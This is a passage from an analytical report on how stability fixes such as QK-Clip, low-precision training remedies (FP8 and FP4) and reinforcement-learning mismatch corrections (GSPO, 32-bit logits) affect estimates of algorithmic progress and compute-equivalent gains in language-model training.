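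DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate of what training Kimi K2 with AdamW instead of Muon would have cost. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, cite 2.788 million GPU-hours and a rental cost of $5.576 million for the full training of DeepSeek-V3, of which pretraining made up about 96 percent. At the same price per operation, Kimi K2's run would have cost about $5 million. Reaching the same loss with AdamW would have cost almost $5 million more if Muon's gain is a factor of 1.9, and roughly $1 million more if it is 1.1 to 1.2. These estimates are probably too low, because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in a cheaper 8-bit format that Moonshot avoided.

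Text may have been harder to find than money. Matching a gain of 1.9 with AdamW at the same model size would mean training on about 30 trillion tokens instead of 15.5 trillion. The Kimi team says it wanted an optimizer that gets more out of each token because high-quality text is limited. For a developer who has run out of good text, the best workaround is worse than the compute figures suggest, so the gain in reach is larger.

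It remains uncertain whether Moonshot could have had Muon's advantage without the clip. It trained its 16-billion-parameter model, Moonlight, with Muon before it introduced QK-Clip. In the study of Muon with latent attention, Muon had fewer loss spikes than AdamW, particularly early in training, so those experiments alone gave no reason to add a fix. The growing logits at 53 billion parameters suggest that a fix was needed, but Muon with some rollbacks or a lower learning rate might still have beaten AdamW at full size. Developers willing to change the attention design could also use a different fix, QK normalization. GLM-4.5, another large Chinese model from 2025, combined it with Muon.

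The compute-equivalent gain from QK-Clip in this run is therefore between 1 and 1.9. It would be close to 1 if Muon could have finished without QK-Clip after a few rollbacks that took little compute, and close to 1.9, Muon's full advantage over AdamW, if AdamW was the best alternative.

### A clipping rule that needed redesign

Motif Technologies found that the same fix could damage a model with a different kind of attention. Its technical report, *Motif 3* (2026), describes a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, 13.2 billion of them active for each token, trained with Muon on about 12.5 trillion tokens. Several query heads in the model share one set of key weights, which saves memory but changes the effect of shrinking those weights with the clip.

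In preliminary experiments, the standard rule, which shrinks queries and keys equally, repeatedly reduced the shared key weights faster than training could restore them, and they eventually fell toward zero. A head in that state gives every token almost the same logit, apart from the separate positional part's contribution, so it loses much of its ability to choose between tokens.

The Motif team attributes the slow recovery to conflicting gradients. When G query heads share a key, their gradients push the key's weights in somewhat different directions and partly cancel. The team estimates that this weakens the signal that rebuilds the key by a factor of √G, while each query keeps its full signal. It therefore shrank the key weights less than the query weights, multiplying the key weights by γ^r and the query weights by γ^(1−r), where r = 1/(1 + √G).

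In Motif 3, 80 query heads share 16 sets of keys, so G is 5 and r is about 0.31. When the largest logit is four times the threshold, the original rule would halve both the query and key weights. The new rule multiplies the key weights by 0.65 and the query weights by 0.38. Both rules reduce the product to a quarter of its original value, so they control the logits equally well.

The clip also requires the largest logit, which FlashAttention, the standard fast program for attention, does not normally provide. Huang and colleagues consider changing that program too invasive for a large run. The Motif team did change it, with negligible extra computation, and applied the clip every 10 steps. This engineering work only had to be done once, but together with the redesign it means that a developer could not simply copy the fix from Kimi K2 and expect the same benefit. Training with no clip might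 even have worked better than training with the standard rule.

### Whether loss spikes do lasting damage

Preventing spikes saves little beyond the rollbacks unless each spike leaves the model slightly worse, in which case even a run that finishes produces a weaker model than it would have without them. *EnergyCal* (Fujitake, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether spikes do lasting harm, although Fujitake designed the experiments to test a fix.

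Fujitake trained a mixture-of-experts model with 4 billion parameters on 1.31 billion tokens. An expert that receives no tokens in a step still has momentum from earlier steps, and the Muon optimizer can turn it into an update. EnergyCal shrinks an expert's update when Muon's direction has low energy, meaning a small sum of squared entries. To measure spikes, Fujitake flagged steps where the loss was well above its recent median and added up the excess, which he calls the spike burden.

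With ordinary Muon at a fixed learning rate, EnergyCal reduced the average burden over three seeds from 84.8 to 4.2 in a mild version and 2.6 in a stronger one. The final loss fell only from 3.190 to 3.186 in both. By the scaling law quoted earlier, training on about 1 percent more text would lower the loss by the same amount at this length of training. Although there were almost 12 spike episodes per run, any lasting damage they did was apparently slight.

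However, the result does not isolate the damage done by spikes. EnergyCal reduced the experts' updates by 3 or 4 percent on average, and Fujitake did not test whether reducing every update by that amount would have worked as well. Smaller updates could have improved the final loss for reasons unrelated to spikes, or slowed learning enough to hide some of the benefit of avoiding spikes.

The apparent damage from spikes was much larger in a second experiment, which used MuonH, a variant of Muon that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant. Loss spikes in the MuonH runs peaked at about 40 on average. EnergyCal cut the spike burden by 99.5 percent and lowered the final loss from 3.276 to 3.235. But the MuonH runs with EnergyCal used twice the learning rate, so the improvement of 0.04 combines the effect of fewer spikes with a gain from retuning.

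Moreover, MuonH without the fix was a poor alternative. Ordinary Muon, the best alternative, had some spikes but reached 3.241 in the same experiment, which leaves EnergyCal an advantage of 0.0065. Ordinary Muon was also faster. Fujitake estimates that if both runs had stopped when Muon finished, MuonH with EnergyCal would have been at 3.245, slightly behind Muon, so the apparent gain disappears at equal running time.

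Some damage may occur before a spike rather than because of it. Huang and colleagues injected arithmetic errors into the training of an 8-billion-parameter model. In one run, the pattern of weight updates became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss started to rise, while the loss and gradients still looked healthy. Restarting that run from 500 steps before the rise would have restored weights that were already affected. The errors were artificial, but the delay is similar to the 3,500 steps that the K2-Horizon team had to go back to get past one of its failures.

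Fujitake's attempts to stop individual spikes are consistent with this. For two spikes, he returned to a saved state just before the spike and froze the weights he suspected of causing it for one update. The loss still rose from about 4.2 to 6.3 in one case and to 6.9 in the other, and he could not establish the cause. These cases make restarts look less reliable than PaLM's training run would suggest, and they favor fixes that operate throughout training.

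### The missing comparison at full size

Almost nobody trains the large model to the end without the fix, because of the cost. *No Second Run* (2026), which describes the training of a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, explains that a full pretraining run takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours over several months and that most projects can afford only one. The model's developers stopped two pilot runs after 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, then made a main run of 11.8 trillion. After the first trillion tokens, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. The team had repaired several training problems between runs, but it had also changed the data and other settings, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the repairs.

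Published reports are also an unrepresentative sample. A company that completes a smooth run with a new fix has good reason to describe it, while one whose run failed despite the fix may publish nothing. Developers who never needed the fix have little reason to mention it. Kimi K2 trained without spikes, so QK-Clip is compatible with a stable run of that size, but this doesn't establish how often a run without the clip would have failed.

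A partial comparison would have taken about 30 percent of the full compute, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, because QK-Clip acted only during the first 70,000 steps of Kimi K2's training and a second run without it could have stopped there. If the second run had kept pace, the clip would have looked unnecessary up to that point, though large logits could still have caused trouble later. If it had diverged, the team could have tried restarts and lower learning rates from its checkpoints and measured how much they slowed training. Even so, chance could strongly affect a comparison between one run with the clip and one without, given how much the random seed mattered in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

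## Fixes that permit lower numerical precision

Lower-precision numbers made DeepSeek-V3 cheaper to train, but their coarser rounding can make training fail, so developers need fixes to use them. These fixes are hard to account for because they can make a run much cheaper without reducing its number of operations.

### Why fewer bits are faster and less stable

Most of the arithmetic in a training run is matrix multiplication. Chips can do more of it per second when the numbers are shorter, and shorter numbers also take less time to fetch from memory. According to NVIDIA's technical report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the peak rate of the company's Blackwell chips is twice as high with 8-bit numbers (FP8) as with 16-bit numbers (BF16). With 4-bit numbers (FP4), the peak is four times the BF16 rate on the GB200 chip and six times on the GB300.

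A whole training run speeds up by less than the operations moved to lower precision. Suppose linear layers take 60 percent of the training time and a developer moves 84 percent of that work to FP4, where it runs four times as fast. The whole run would then be 1.6 times as fast. *μnit Scaling* (2025) reports that FP8 training was 25 to 33 percent faster than BF16 training for models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, although FP8 has twice the peak rate.

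The standard FP4 format has only 15 distinct values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Magnitudes above 6 are out of range, those below 0.25 round to zero, and 5 has to round to 4 or 6. This is harder to work with in language models because a few of their activations (the numbers passed between layers) are far larger than the rest. SwiGLU, a popular function inside the layers, is one source of these outliers. *PowLU* (2026) points out that SwiGLU's output approaches the square of its input. An input of 22 would give about 484, which exceeds 448, the largest number in a common FP8 format.

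### How the remedies work

To fit a group of numbers into the narrow range, the training program divides them by a scale factor that brings the largest to 6 before rounding, then reverses the division after the multiplication. If the largest number is 60, the factor is 10, and anything below 2.5 rounds to zero. If a whole matrix shared one factor, a single outlier of 60 would cause small values throughout the matrix to round to zero. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format uses a separate factor for each block of 16 numbers, so an outlier affects only its own block.

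The scale factors also need enough precision. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, gives each block of 32 numbers one scale factor, which must be a power of two. For a block whose largest number is 3.1, the ideal factor is about 0.52, but the program normally rounds it up to 1 to stay within the format's range. The 3.1 then becomes a 3, and the block never uses the values 4 and 6. NVFP4 stores each factor as an 8-bit number with finer steps and adds one 32-bit factor for the whole matrix.

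Random rotations spread outliers over their neighbors. The usual method, a random Hadamard transform, multiplies a block by a matrix whose entries have equal size and partly random signs. For a block of 16 numbers, each matrix entry is 1/4 or −1/4, so one 60 and fifteen zeros become sixteen values of 15 or −15. The block's scale factor falls from 10 to 2.5. The program rotates both matrices in a multiplication and the rotations cancel, so the product would be the same in exact arithmetic.

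Stochastic rounding removes a systematic error in ordinary rounding, which always turns a scaled gradient of 0.1 into zero. If this happens at every step, the weight never moves. Stochastic rounding turns 0.1 into 0.5 with a probability of 20 percent and into zero otherwise, so the average is still 0.1. However, the added noise can destabilize training. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the NVIDIA team found that training was stable with stochastic rounding of the gradients but diverged with stochastic rounding of the weights or activations.

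Some layers are too sensitive for 4 bits even with these remedies, so developers keep them at higher precision. The last few layers are the most sensitive. The team's models diverged when every linear layer used FP4. In its largest model, the team kept 16 percent of the linear layers in BF16. It also kept attention, normalization and the output layer at their original precision, and stored the master copy of the weights in FP32.

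Developers can also change the model so that it produces fewer extreme numbers. *PowLU* replaces SwiGLU with a function that grows more slowly for large inputs. It was competitive with SwiGLU in models of 7.9 billion and 124 billion parameters, so the gain at fixed settings was small at most. QK-Clip can also limit extreme numbers by shrinking the query and key weights when attention logits grow too large.

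### Late failures in FP8

In 2024, Fishman and colleagues reported that FP8 training could become unstable after a long period of apparently normal progress, and they proposed a modified SwiGLU as a remedy. *Apertus* (2025) describes a similar problem with the open model of that name. After about 8 trillion tokens, its developers switched the 8-billion-parameter version to FP8. Throughput rose by 26 percent, and the loss rose by only about 0.01. Training was stable for 300 billion tokens, but then the loss rose substantially, and the developers rolled back the change. If they discarded all 300 billion tokens of training, they lost the time needed to train on about 240 billion in the original format. In later work, some of the same researchers changed the order of the normalization layers, which reduced outliers and made FP8 training more stable.

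Larger models can also fail where smaller ones succeed. In the *μnit Scaling* experiments, a standard 13-billion-parameter model did not converge properly in FP8. A redesigned version, which keeps numbers near a size that FP8 represents well, matched the quality of BF16 training. The fix therefore made FP8's speed-up usable for that 13-billion-parameter model.

DeepSeek-V3's smooth run had already shown that FP8 could work at a much larger scale. NVIDIA later based an FP8 baseline on DeepSeek's method. The baseline uses a separate scale factor for each 128-by-128 block of weights and each group of 128 activations or gradients, and it keeps the first block of layers and the last two blocks in BF16.

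### Training in FP4

The NVIDIA team compared its FP4 method with this FP8 baseline by using each to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens of text. The FP4 loss was less than 1 percent higher for most of the run, but the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5 percent as the learning rate fell at the end. Scores on most benchmarks were close. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58 and the FP8 model 62.62. The FP4 model was about 3 points behind in coding, which the team suspects could be noise. The report includes no measurement of how much faster the FP4 run was.

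To see whether each remedy was necessary, the team continued training the 12-billion-parameter model from the 3.43-trillion-token point with one remedy removed at a time. The loss got worse when they removed stochastic rounding, rotations or a scaling scheme that gives each weight the same rounded value in the forward and backward calculations. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, by contrast, the rotation's size and random signs made no noticeable difference, so tests on small models alone would have undervalued these details.

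A fix that seems necessary can still be replaced. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) replaced the consistent weight scaling with finer scale factors, and the loss improved. They also rotated the inputs to both gradient calculations, chose between two possible scale factors for many blocks, and replaced stochastic rounding with a method that also avoids bias but adds less error. After 1 trillion tokens, the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model was less than 1.2 percent above that of BF16 training. For a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, the gap was less than 0.81 percent. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller, respectively, than with NVIDIA's 2025 method.

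Even with the improved method, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens when all its linear layers used FP4. Earlier researchers had trained smaller models for shorter periods without any high-precision layers. Agrusa and colleagues also found that the methods' ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. Short tests can identify methods that fail quickly, but they are a poor way to choose among the rest.

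It is also unclear how well these methods will work in larger models. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (2025) combined Fishman and colleagues' modified SwiGLU with scaling and stochastic rounding in Llama-type models, but the loss gap to BF16 still grew with model size.

### Choosing between a fix and more bits

Developers can sometimes prevent a training breakdown with either a stability fix or higher numerical precision. Chen and colleagues tested this for drift in the output logits, which is harmless in exact arithmetic. They trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens and varied only the precision of the output layer. At a learning rate of 0.1, all five runs with a standard BF16 output layer diverged, and none of the five with an FP32 output layer did. At 0.01, the standard BF16 runs were stable, but all five runs that also stored the output layer's weights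 in BF16 diverged.

Z-loss, μ-centering and a different optimizer for the output layer also prevented the failures at a learning rate of 0.1 in standard BF16. All three kept the rounding error in the logits bounded. An FP32 output layer makes the multiplication much slower and doubles the memory the logits take, so the advantage of these fixes over that workaround is the time and memory they save. Chen and colleagues produced the failures with very high learning rates and did not test FP8, so the saving in ordinary large runs is uncertain.

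QK-Clip improved both stability and precision in *DriveZero* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report on a self-driving system. Xiaomi trained the system's vision model with and without the clip, using a threshold of 1,000 for the attention logits. With the clip, training had no loss spikes and ended at a lower loss. The company then converted the model from FP32 to FP16, a 16-bit format with a narrower range than BF16, and compared the outputs before and after:

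| Training method | Largest attention logit | Mean error after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | 308,320 | 0.109 |
| QK normalization | 5,125 | 0.032 |
| QK-Clip | 995 | 0.004 |

Without a fix, the largest logit is almost five times the largest number FP16 can represent. QK-Clip reduced the mean error by 96 percent, compared with 71 percent for QK normalization. Xiaomi converted the model after training, so the result concerns the cost of running the model and does not show that QK-Clip would make FP16 training work. But it does mean that comparing training losses would miss part of the fix's benefit.

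### Gains per operation and per hour

A multiplication counts as one operation whether the numbers have 4 bits or 16. Suppose a low-precision run processes text 1.5 times as fast as a BF16 run but ends at a slightly higher loss, which BF16 training could have reached with 3 percent less compute. Its compute-equivalent gain is 0.97, slightly worse than BF16. But the developer gets 1.5 times as many operations from the same chip-hours, so the gain per chip-hour is 1.5 × 0.97, or about 1.46. The gain per dollar is also 1.46 if the price per chip-hour is the same, but it falls to 1.12 if the faster chip costs 1.3 times as much per hour as the one it replaces.

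Effective compute includes the whole benefit, but if the fix made the speed-up possible, that benefit is misattributed to additional compute. Over the same chip-hours, training compute rises by a factor of 1.5 and the compute-equivalent gain is 0.97, so effective compute rises by a factor of 1.46. Because the compute-equivalent gain is below 1, the algorithms appear to have become slightly worse.

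The 3 percent in this example is probably too low for FP4. The NVIDIA team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in each 4-bit format and found loss gaps to BF16 of about 1.5 percent for NVFP4 and 2.5 percent for MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36 percent more text to match NVFP4, so one percentage point of loss was worth about 36 percent of compute. If this rate holds for smaller gaps and other models, a 3 percent compute penalty corresponds to a loss gap of only 0.1 percent. The larger gaps measured so far would change the result considerably:

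| Case | Speed relative to BF16 | Gain per FLOP | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gap worth 3 percent of compute | 1.5 | 0.97 | 1.46 |
| Loss gap of 0.81 percent | 1.5 | 0.78 | 1.17 |
| Loss gap of 1.5 percent | 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| No loss gap, last 18 percent of run at the old speed | 1.38 | 1.00 | 1.38 |

The speeds are assumptions and the conversion from loss to compute is rough, but with a loss gap of 1.5 percent, the low-precision run would have to be about 1.6 times as fast to break even. The last case is based on another of the team's experiments, in which it switched the 12-billion-parameter model back to BF16 after 8.2 trillion of its 10 trillion tokens. The loss then matched the FP8 baseline. The switch slows training somewhat, but in this example it is worthwhile because it closes the loss gap.

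The answer also depends on the measure of performance. The MMLU-Pro scores of the 12-billion-parameter models alone show almost no penalty for FP4 and imply a gain per FLOP close to 1. But benchmark scores are noisy and may not reflect a small difference in loss.

Some accounts of algorithmic progress already count time savings. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a combined compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5 for three techniques, including FlashAttention. FlashAttention does essentially the same calculation faster, so a strict count of operations would give it a gain of about 1. Josephson also lists mixed-precision training among the algorithmic improvements behind DeepSeek-V3, without arguing for that classification, and compares the model's 2.8 million GPU-hours with about 31 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

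### The chip, the format and the fix

A low-precision speed-up needs a chip that multiplies short numbers quickly, a format that represents them well enough and fixes that keep training stable. Existing experiments change one of these while keeping the others roughly the same. Replacing a GB200 with a GB300 raises the peak FP4 rate from four times the BF16 rate to six times. MXFP4 and NVFP4 have the same peak rate on these chips, so the roughly 26 percent saving in training text from using NVFP4 can be credited mainly to the format. The improvements by Agrusa and colleagues used the same format and type of chip as the older method. At the rate of 36 percent per percentage point, they were equivalent to about 8 percent of compute for the 8-billion-parameter model and 12 percent for the mixture of experts.

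These figures describe improvements to a method that already works. Without a fix, FP4 training would diverge and the developer would probably return to FP8, which has a half to a third of FP4's peak rate. One could then credit the fix with the entire advantage over FP8. But one could equally credit the chip, since the same fix would save little or no time on a chip without fast FP4 arithmetic. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), a study of 4-bit training on Huawei's chips, acknowledges that NVFP4 "requires algorithmic support for stable training".

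The fix produces the whole saving for a developer who already owns the chips, because the fast circuits would otherwise go unused. A developer deciding whether to buy the chips needs both the purchase and the fix to get the saving, and has to weigh the price of the chips against it. NVIDIA designed the chip, the format and the 2025 training method, so its own results give no natural way to divide the credit among them.

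## Stability fixes in reinforcement learning and the level a run can reach

The fixes described so far mostly concern pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, and this stage has its own instabilities. Some fixes help a run reach the same final level of performance sooner, while others seem to raise that level. If a fix raises the final level, a developer without it cannot catch up by training longer.

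### Why reinforcement learning runs collapse

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, often in mathematics or programming, and a program checks them. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward for that problem from the answer's own reward. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25, before any rescaling. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

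Developers usually run two programs on the same weights. An inference engine generates answers quickly, and a trainer calculates the updates. The programs calculate and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that this biases the updates, because the trainer calculates them from answers drawn from a slightly different distribution than its own.

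The gap widens if the engine keeps generating text with old weights while the trainer updates them, which developers allow because it keeps the chips busy. A common correction, importance sampling, multiplies a token's contribution by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the engine's. A token with a probability of 0.3 in the trainer and 0.2 in the engine gets a weight of 1.5. Algorithms limit these ratios because some are extreme. GRPO also stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far from its old value.

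Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that rounding differences stay roughly constant during training, whereas the effect of stale weights can grow, because each biased update moves the trainer further from the engine and biases the next update more. A fix that works for one of these causes of mismatch can fail for the other. In 40-step runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, a correction called score centering matched the 46.5 percent accuracy of normal training when the engine used 8-bit numbers, but reached only 12.2 percent with stale weights. Combining it with importance sampling raised the stale-weight result to 32.0 percent.

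### Ceiling and speed

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a run's progress with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R(C) is the pass rate, the share of correct answers, after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is there. After ten times C_mid, a run with B = 1 has made 91 percent of its gain and one with B = 2 has made 99 percent.

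Suppose two methods start at a pass rate of 0.2 and have the same B of 1.92 and C_mid of 2,542 GPU-hours, but one has a ceiling of 0.52 and the other 0.61. The method with the lower ceiling needs 1.3 times as much compute as the other to reach 0.40, 2.4 times as much to reach 0.50 and over 10 times as much to reach 0.519. It never reaches 0.52, so the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value at or above 0.52. If the methods differed only in C_mid, the compute ratio would be the same at every pass rate.

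### Which changes moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems. They started from a baseline similar to GRPO and tested one change at a time.

Calculating the output logits in 32-bit precision, in both the engine and the trainer, raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. MiniMax-M1's developers had already introduced this fix after finding that the mismatch was especially large in the output layer. The baseline used a loss function called DAPO to turn rewards into updates, and replacing it with either CISPO or GSPO also raised the ceiling considerably. CISPO caps the importance ratio but still lets every token contribute to the update. With DAPO, the ceiling also depended on the clipping threshold, an ordinary tuning setting.

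According to Khatri and colleagues, most other choices mainly affected speed, including how to average the loss over answers, how to rescale the advantages and whether to penalize long answers. PipelineRL updates the engine's weights while the engine is still generating answers. In the main text, Khatri and colleagues say that this makes training much faster and leaves the ceiling similar, but in an appendix they say that it also raises the ceiling.

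The team combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL and fitted the curve to several versions of it:

| Version of ScaleRL | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

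Larger batches and longer answers raised the level a run could reach but slowed learning, so the standard version would have looked better in a short test. The 0.09 gain from using 32-bit logits in the baseline was almost as large as the 0.10 gain from switching to Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model.

However, most of the gain from 32-bit logits disappeared once the other improvements were in place. The team removed one component of ScaleRL at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings were within 0.02 of each other. The team had run the full recipe three times and expected about that much variation by chance. Going back to ordinary precision made little difference, perhaps because CISPO already limits the harm from extreme ratios. Going back to DAPO left the ceiling about the same but lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. The same fix can thus raise the ceiling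 in one recipe and affect only the speed in another. On Scout, though, 32-bit logits still helped with the rest of ScaleRL in place.

### Narrowing the mismatch at its source

Qi and colleagues traced the mismatch to the coarse rounding of BF16. After 1, the next number BF16 can represent is about 1.008, whereas in FP16 it is about 1.001. Small differences add up over the thousands of tokens in an answer, and FP16 made the mismatch for whole answers about 24 times smaller. FP16 has a narrower range than BF16, but this matters less after pretraining has settled the typical size of the model's numbers. Unlike the low-precision formats used to speed up pretraining, FP16 has as many bits as BF16 and runs about as fast.

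To test whether this raised the level a run could reach, the team chose 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved in 20 to 80 percent of attempts. A sound method should eventually bring the model close to 100 percent on them. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73 percent in one software framework and 84 percent in another, then collapsed. Importance sampling on individual tokens delayed the collapse and raised the peaks to 82 and 88 percent. Only a correction applied to whole answers kept BF16 training stable, and it reached 95 percent. FP16 training reached 99 percent, and the choice of algorithm then made almost no difference. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the stable BF16 method scored 34 percent and FP16 scored 39 percent.

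The gap between 95 and 99 percent is better evidence of a ceiling than the collapses are, because both methods kept running. The gap may partly reflect speed, since the stable BF16 method learned slowly. But Qi and colleagues also give a reason to expect it to last. Training optimizes the weights for the trainer's rounding, while users receive answers from the inference engine, which rounds differently. Neither correcting the updates nor training longer removes this difference.

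They also cite earlier findings that a 32-bit output layer alone does not prevent collapse. This is consistent with the results of Khatri and colleagues, whose baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours without 32-bit logits and after about 6,000 with them.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect more cleanly. The researchers built an inference engine, VeXact, whose probabilities exactly match the trainer's, and compared it with a standard engine. They used a simple algorithm that updates the weights only once per batch, so stale weights could not affect the results. With the standard engine, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model began to deteriorate after 280 steps, and its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753. Keeping the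 best checkpoint from the standard run would have avoided the decline, but its reward would still have been well below 0.753.

In a smaller model trained with the standard engine, updates moved 17.3 percent of token probabilities in the opposite direction from the one intended by the training objective. With VeXact, none moved the wrong way. However, a combination of existing corrections closely tracked the VeXact run, so eliminating the mismatch gains much less over those corrections than over an uncorrected run.

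### Correcting whole answers

GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) accepts that token probabilities will fluctuate and relies on a more stable quantity. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that since the reward applies to a whole answer, the correction should too. For an answer y, GSPO calculates

s = (π_new(y)/π_old(y))^(1/|y|),

where π is the model's probability of writing the answer before or after the updates and |y| is the answer's length in tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If the probability of one token in a 10,000-token answer doubles and the others stay the same, s is only 1.00007. That is within the range of 0.9997 to 1.0004 that Zheng and colleagues allowed, whereas the single token's ratio of 2 is far outside the range they used for GRPO.

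This matters most in mixture-of-experts models, where a small update can send a token to different experts. In a 30-billion-parameter model, about 10 percent of the active experts changed after each update. GRPO trained properly only when Alibaba's Qwen team recorded the old choice of experts and reused it, which takes extra memory and communication. GSPO stayed stable without this workaround and, at the same compute, reached higher accuracy than GRPO did with it. The team then used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

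Zheng and colleagues did not fit ceilings, so their curves do not show how much of the advantage would remain if GRPO ran much longer. They report that GRPO's collapse was often irreversible, even after they returned to an earlier checkpoint and carefully retuned the settings. Restarts, which rescued many of the pretraining runs described earlier, may therefore be a poor alternative to a stability fix here.

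In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, GSPO sometimes diverged partway through training. Restarting from a checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but repeatedly failed for Scout. It is also unclear which part of GSPO helps. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the importance weights but kept the clipping of whole answers, and the learning curves barely changed.

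### Whether more compute could close the gap

A fix that stops a run from collapsing can reasonably be described as only removing an obstacle to scaling, but that description fits poorly when the fix raises a plateau. Once a run has leveled off at 0.52, more compute no longer improves the model. If a fix raises that plateau to 0.61, the gain comes from the method, because no amount of further training would have produced it without the fix.

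This argument holds the model and the training data constant, as the formula does. A developer could instead put the extra compute into a larger model. Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, though a larger model also takes more compute to pretrain and use. The ceiling therefore limits what longer training can achieve with a given model, but the developer may still be able to exceed it with a larger one.

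A more serious objection is that nobody has observed a ceiling at unlimited compute. The baseline's ceiling of 0.52 is particularly uncertain because Khatri and colleagues ran these early comparisons for only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours and discarded the first 1,500, which left about 15 measurements for fitting the curve. The estimated ceiling also depends on the formula. For their longest run, an S-curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, while a power law fitted to the same data gave 1.0. The S-curve then predicted the next 50,000 GPU-hours well, so the ceilings of the stable recipes deserve more confidence than the baseline's.

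Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a formula that has no ceiling, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. Both fitted the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter model almost equally well. When they extended the runs to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute, the run trained on mathematics followed the formula without a ceiling more closely, while the run trained on mathematics and programming leveled off. A good S-curve fit to the early part of a run is therefore weak evidence that a ceiling exists.

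Longer runs would help, but they take a lot of compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates ceilings only for models with 20 million parameters, because larger ones would have needed about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute per run. The ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher for models with a lower pretraining loss, so part of a reinforcement learning method's apparent limit may come from the model it started with.

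Better tuning could also raise the level the old method can reach, as the effect of DAPO's clipping threshold suggests. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as a problem of optimization and lowers the learning rate when answers suddenly become longer, an early sign of instability. This stabilized training and gave a higher peak than importance sampling or a constant learning rate. A better learning-rate schedule might therefore provide some of the gain that other teams attribute to new algorithms or number formats.

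An obvious test would be to train a model with and without 32-bit logits far beyond the point where progress seems to stop. Scout is a better candidate for this test than the baseline, because 32-bit logits still improved its training when the other fixes were in place. The baseline becomes unstable before it reaches a convincing plateau, and adding enough other fixes to keep it stable removes most of the difference 32-bit logits make at 8 billion parameters.

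## How estimates of algorithmic progress record an enabling fix

Several teams have tried to measure how fast AI algorithms improve, usually by how much training compute they save. The teams did not design their methods with stability fixes in mind, so how they count such a fix depends on choices they made for other reasons. Depending on the method, a fix that makes larger runs possible can have almost no effect on the estimate or an unlimited one.

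### The gain as a function of compute

Gundlach and colleagues treat a compute-equivalent gain, which is often quoted as a single number, as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new method reaches it with C/f(C). For example, if f(10²²) is 4, the new method needs 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP to match a run of the old method that used 10²² FLOP.

For a scale-dependent method, f changes with compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues replaced it with the "Chinchilla" rule, which gives text a larger share. Ho and colleagues calculated that the newer rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at GPT-2's scale and 4 at PaLM's.

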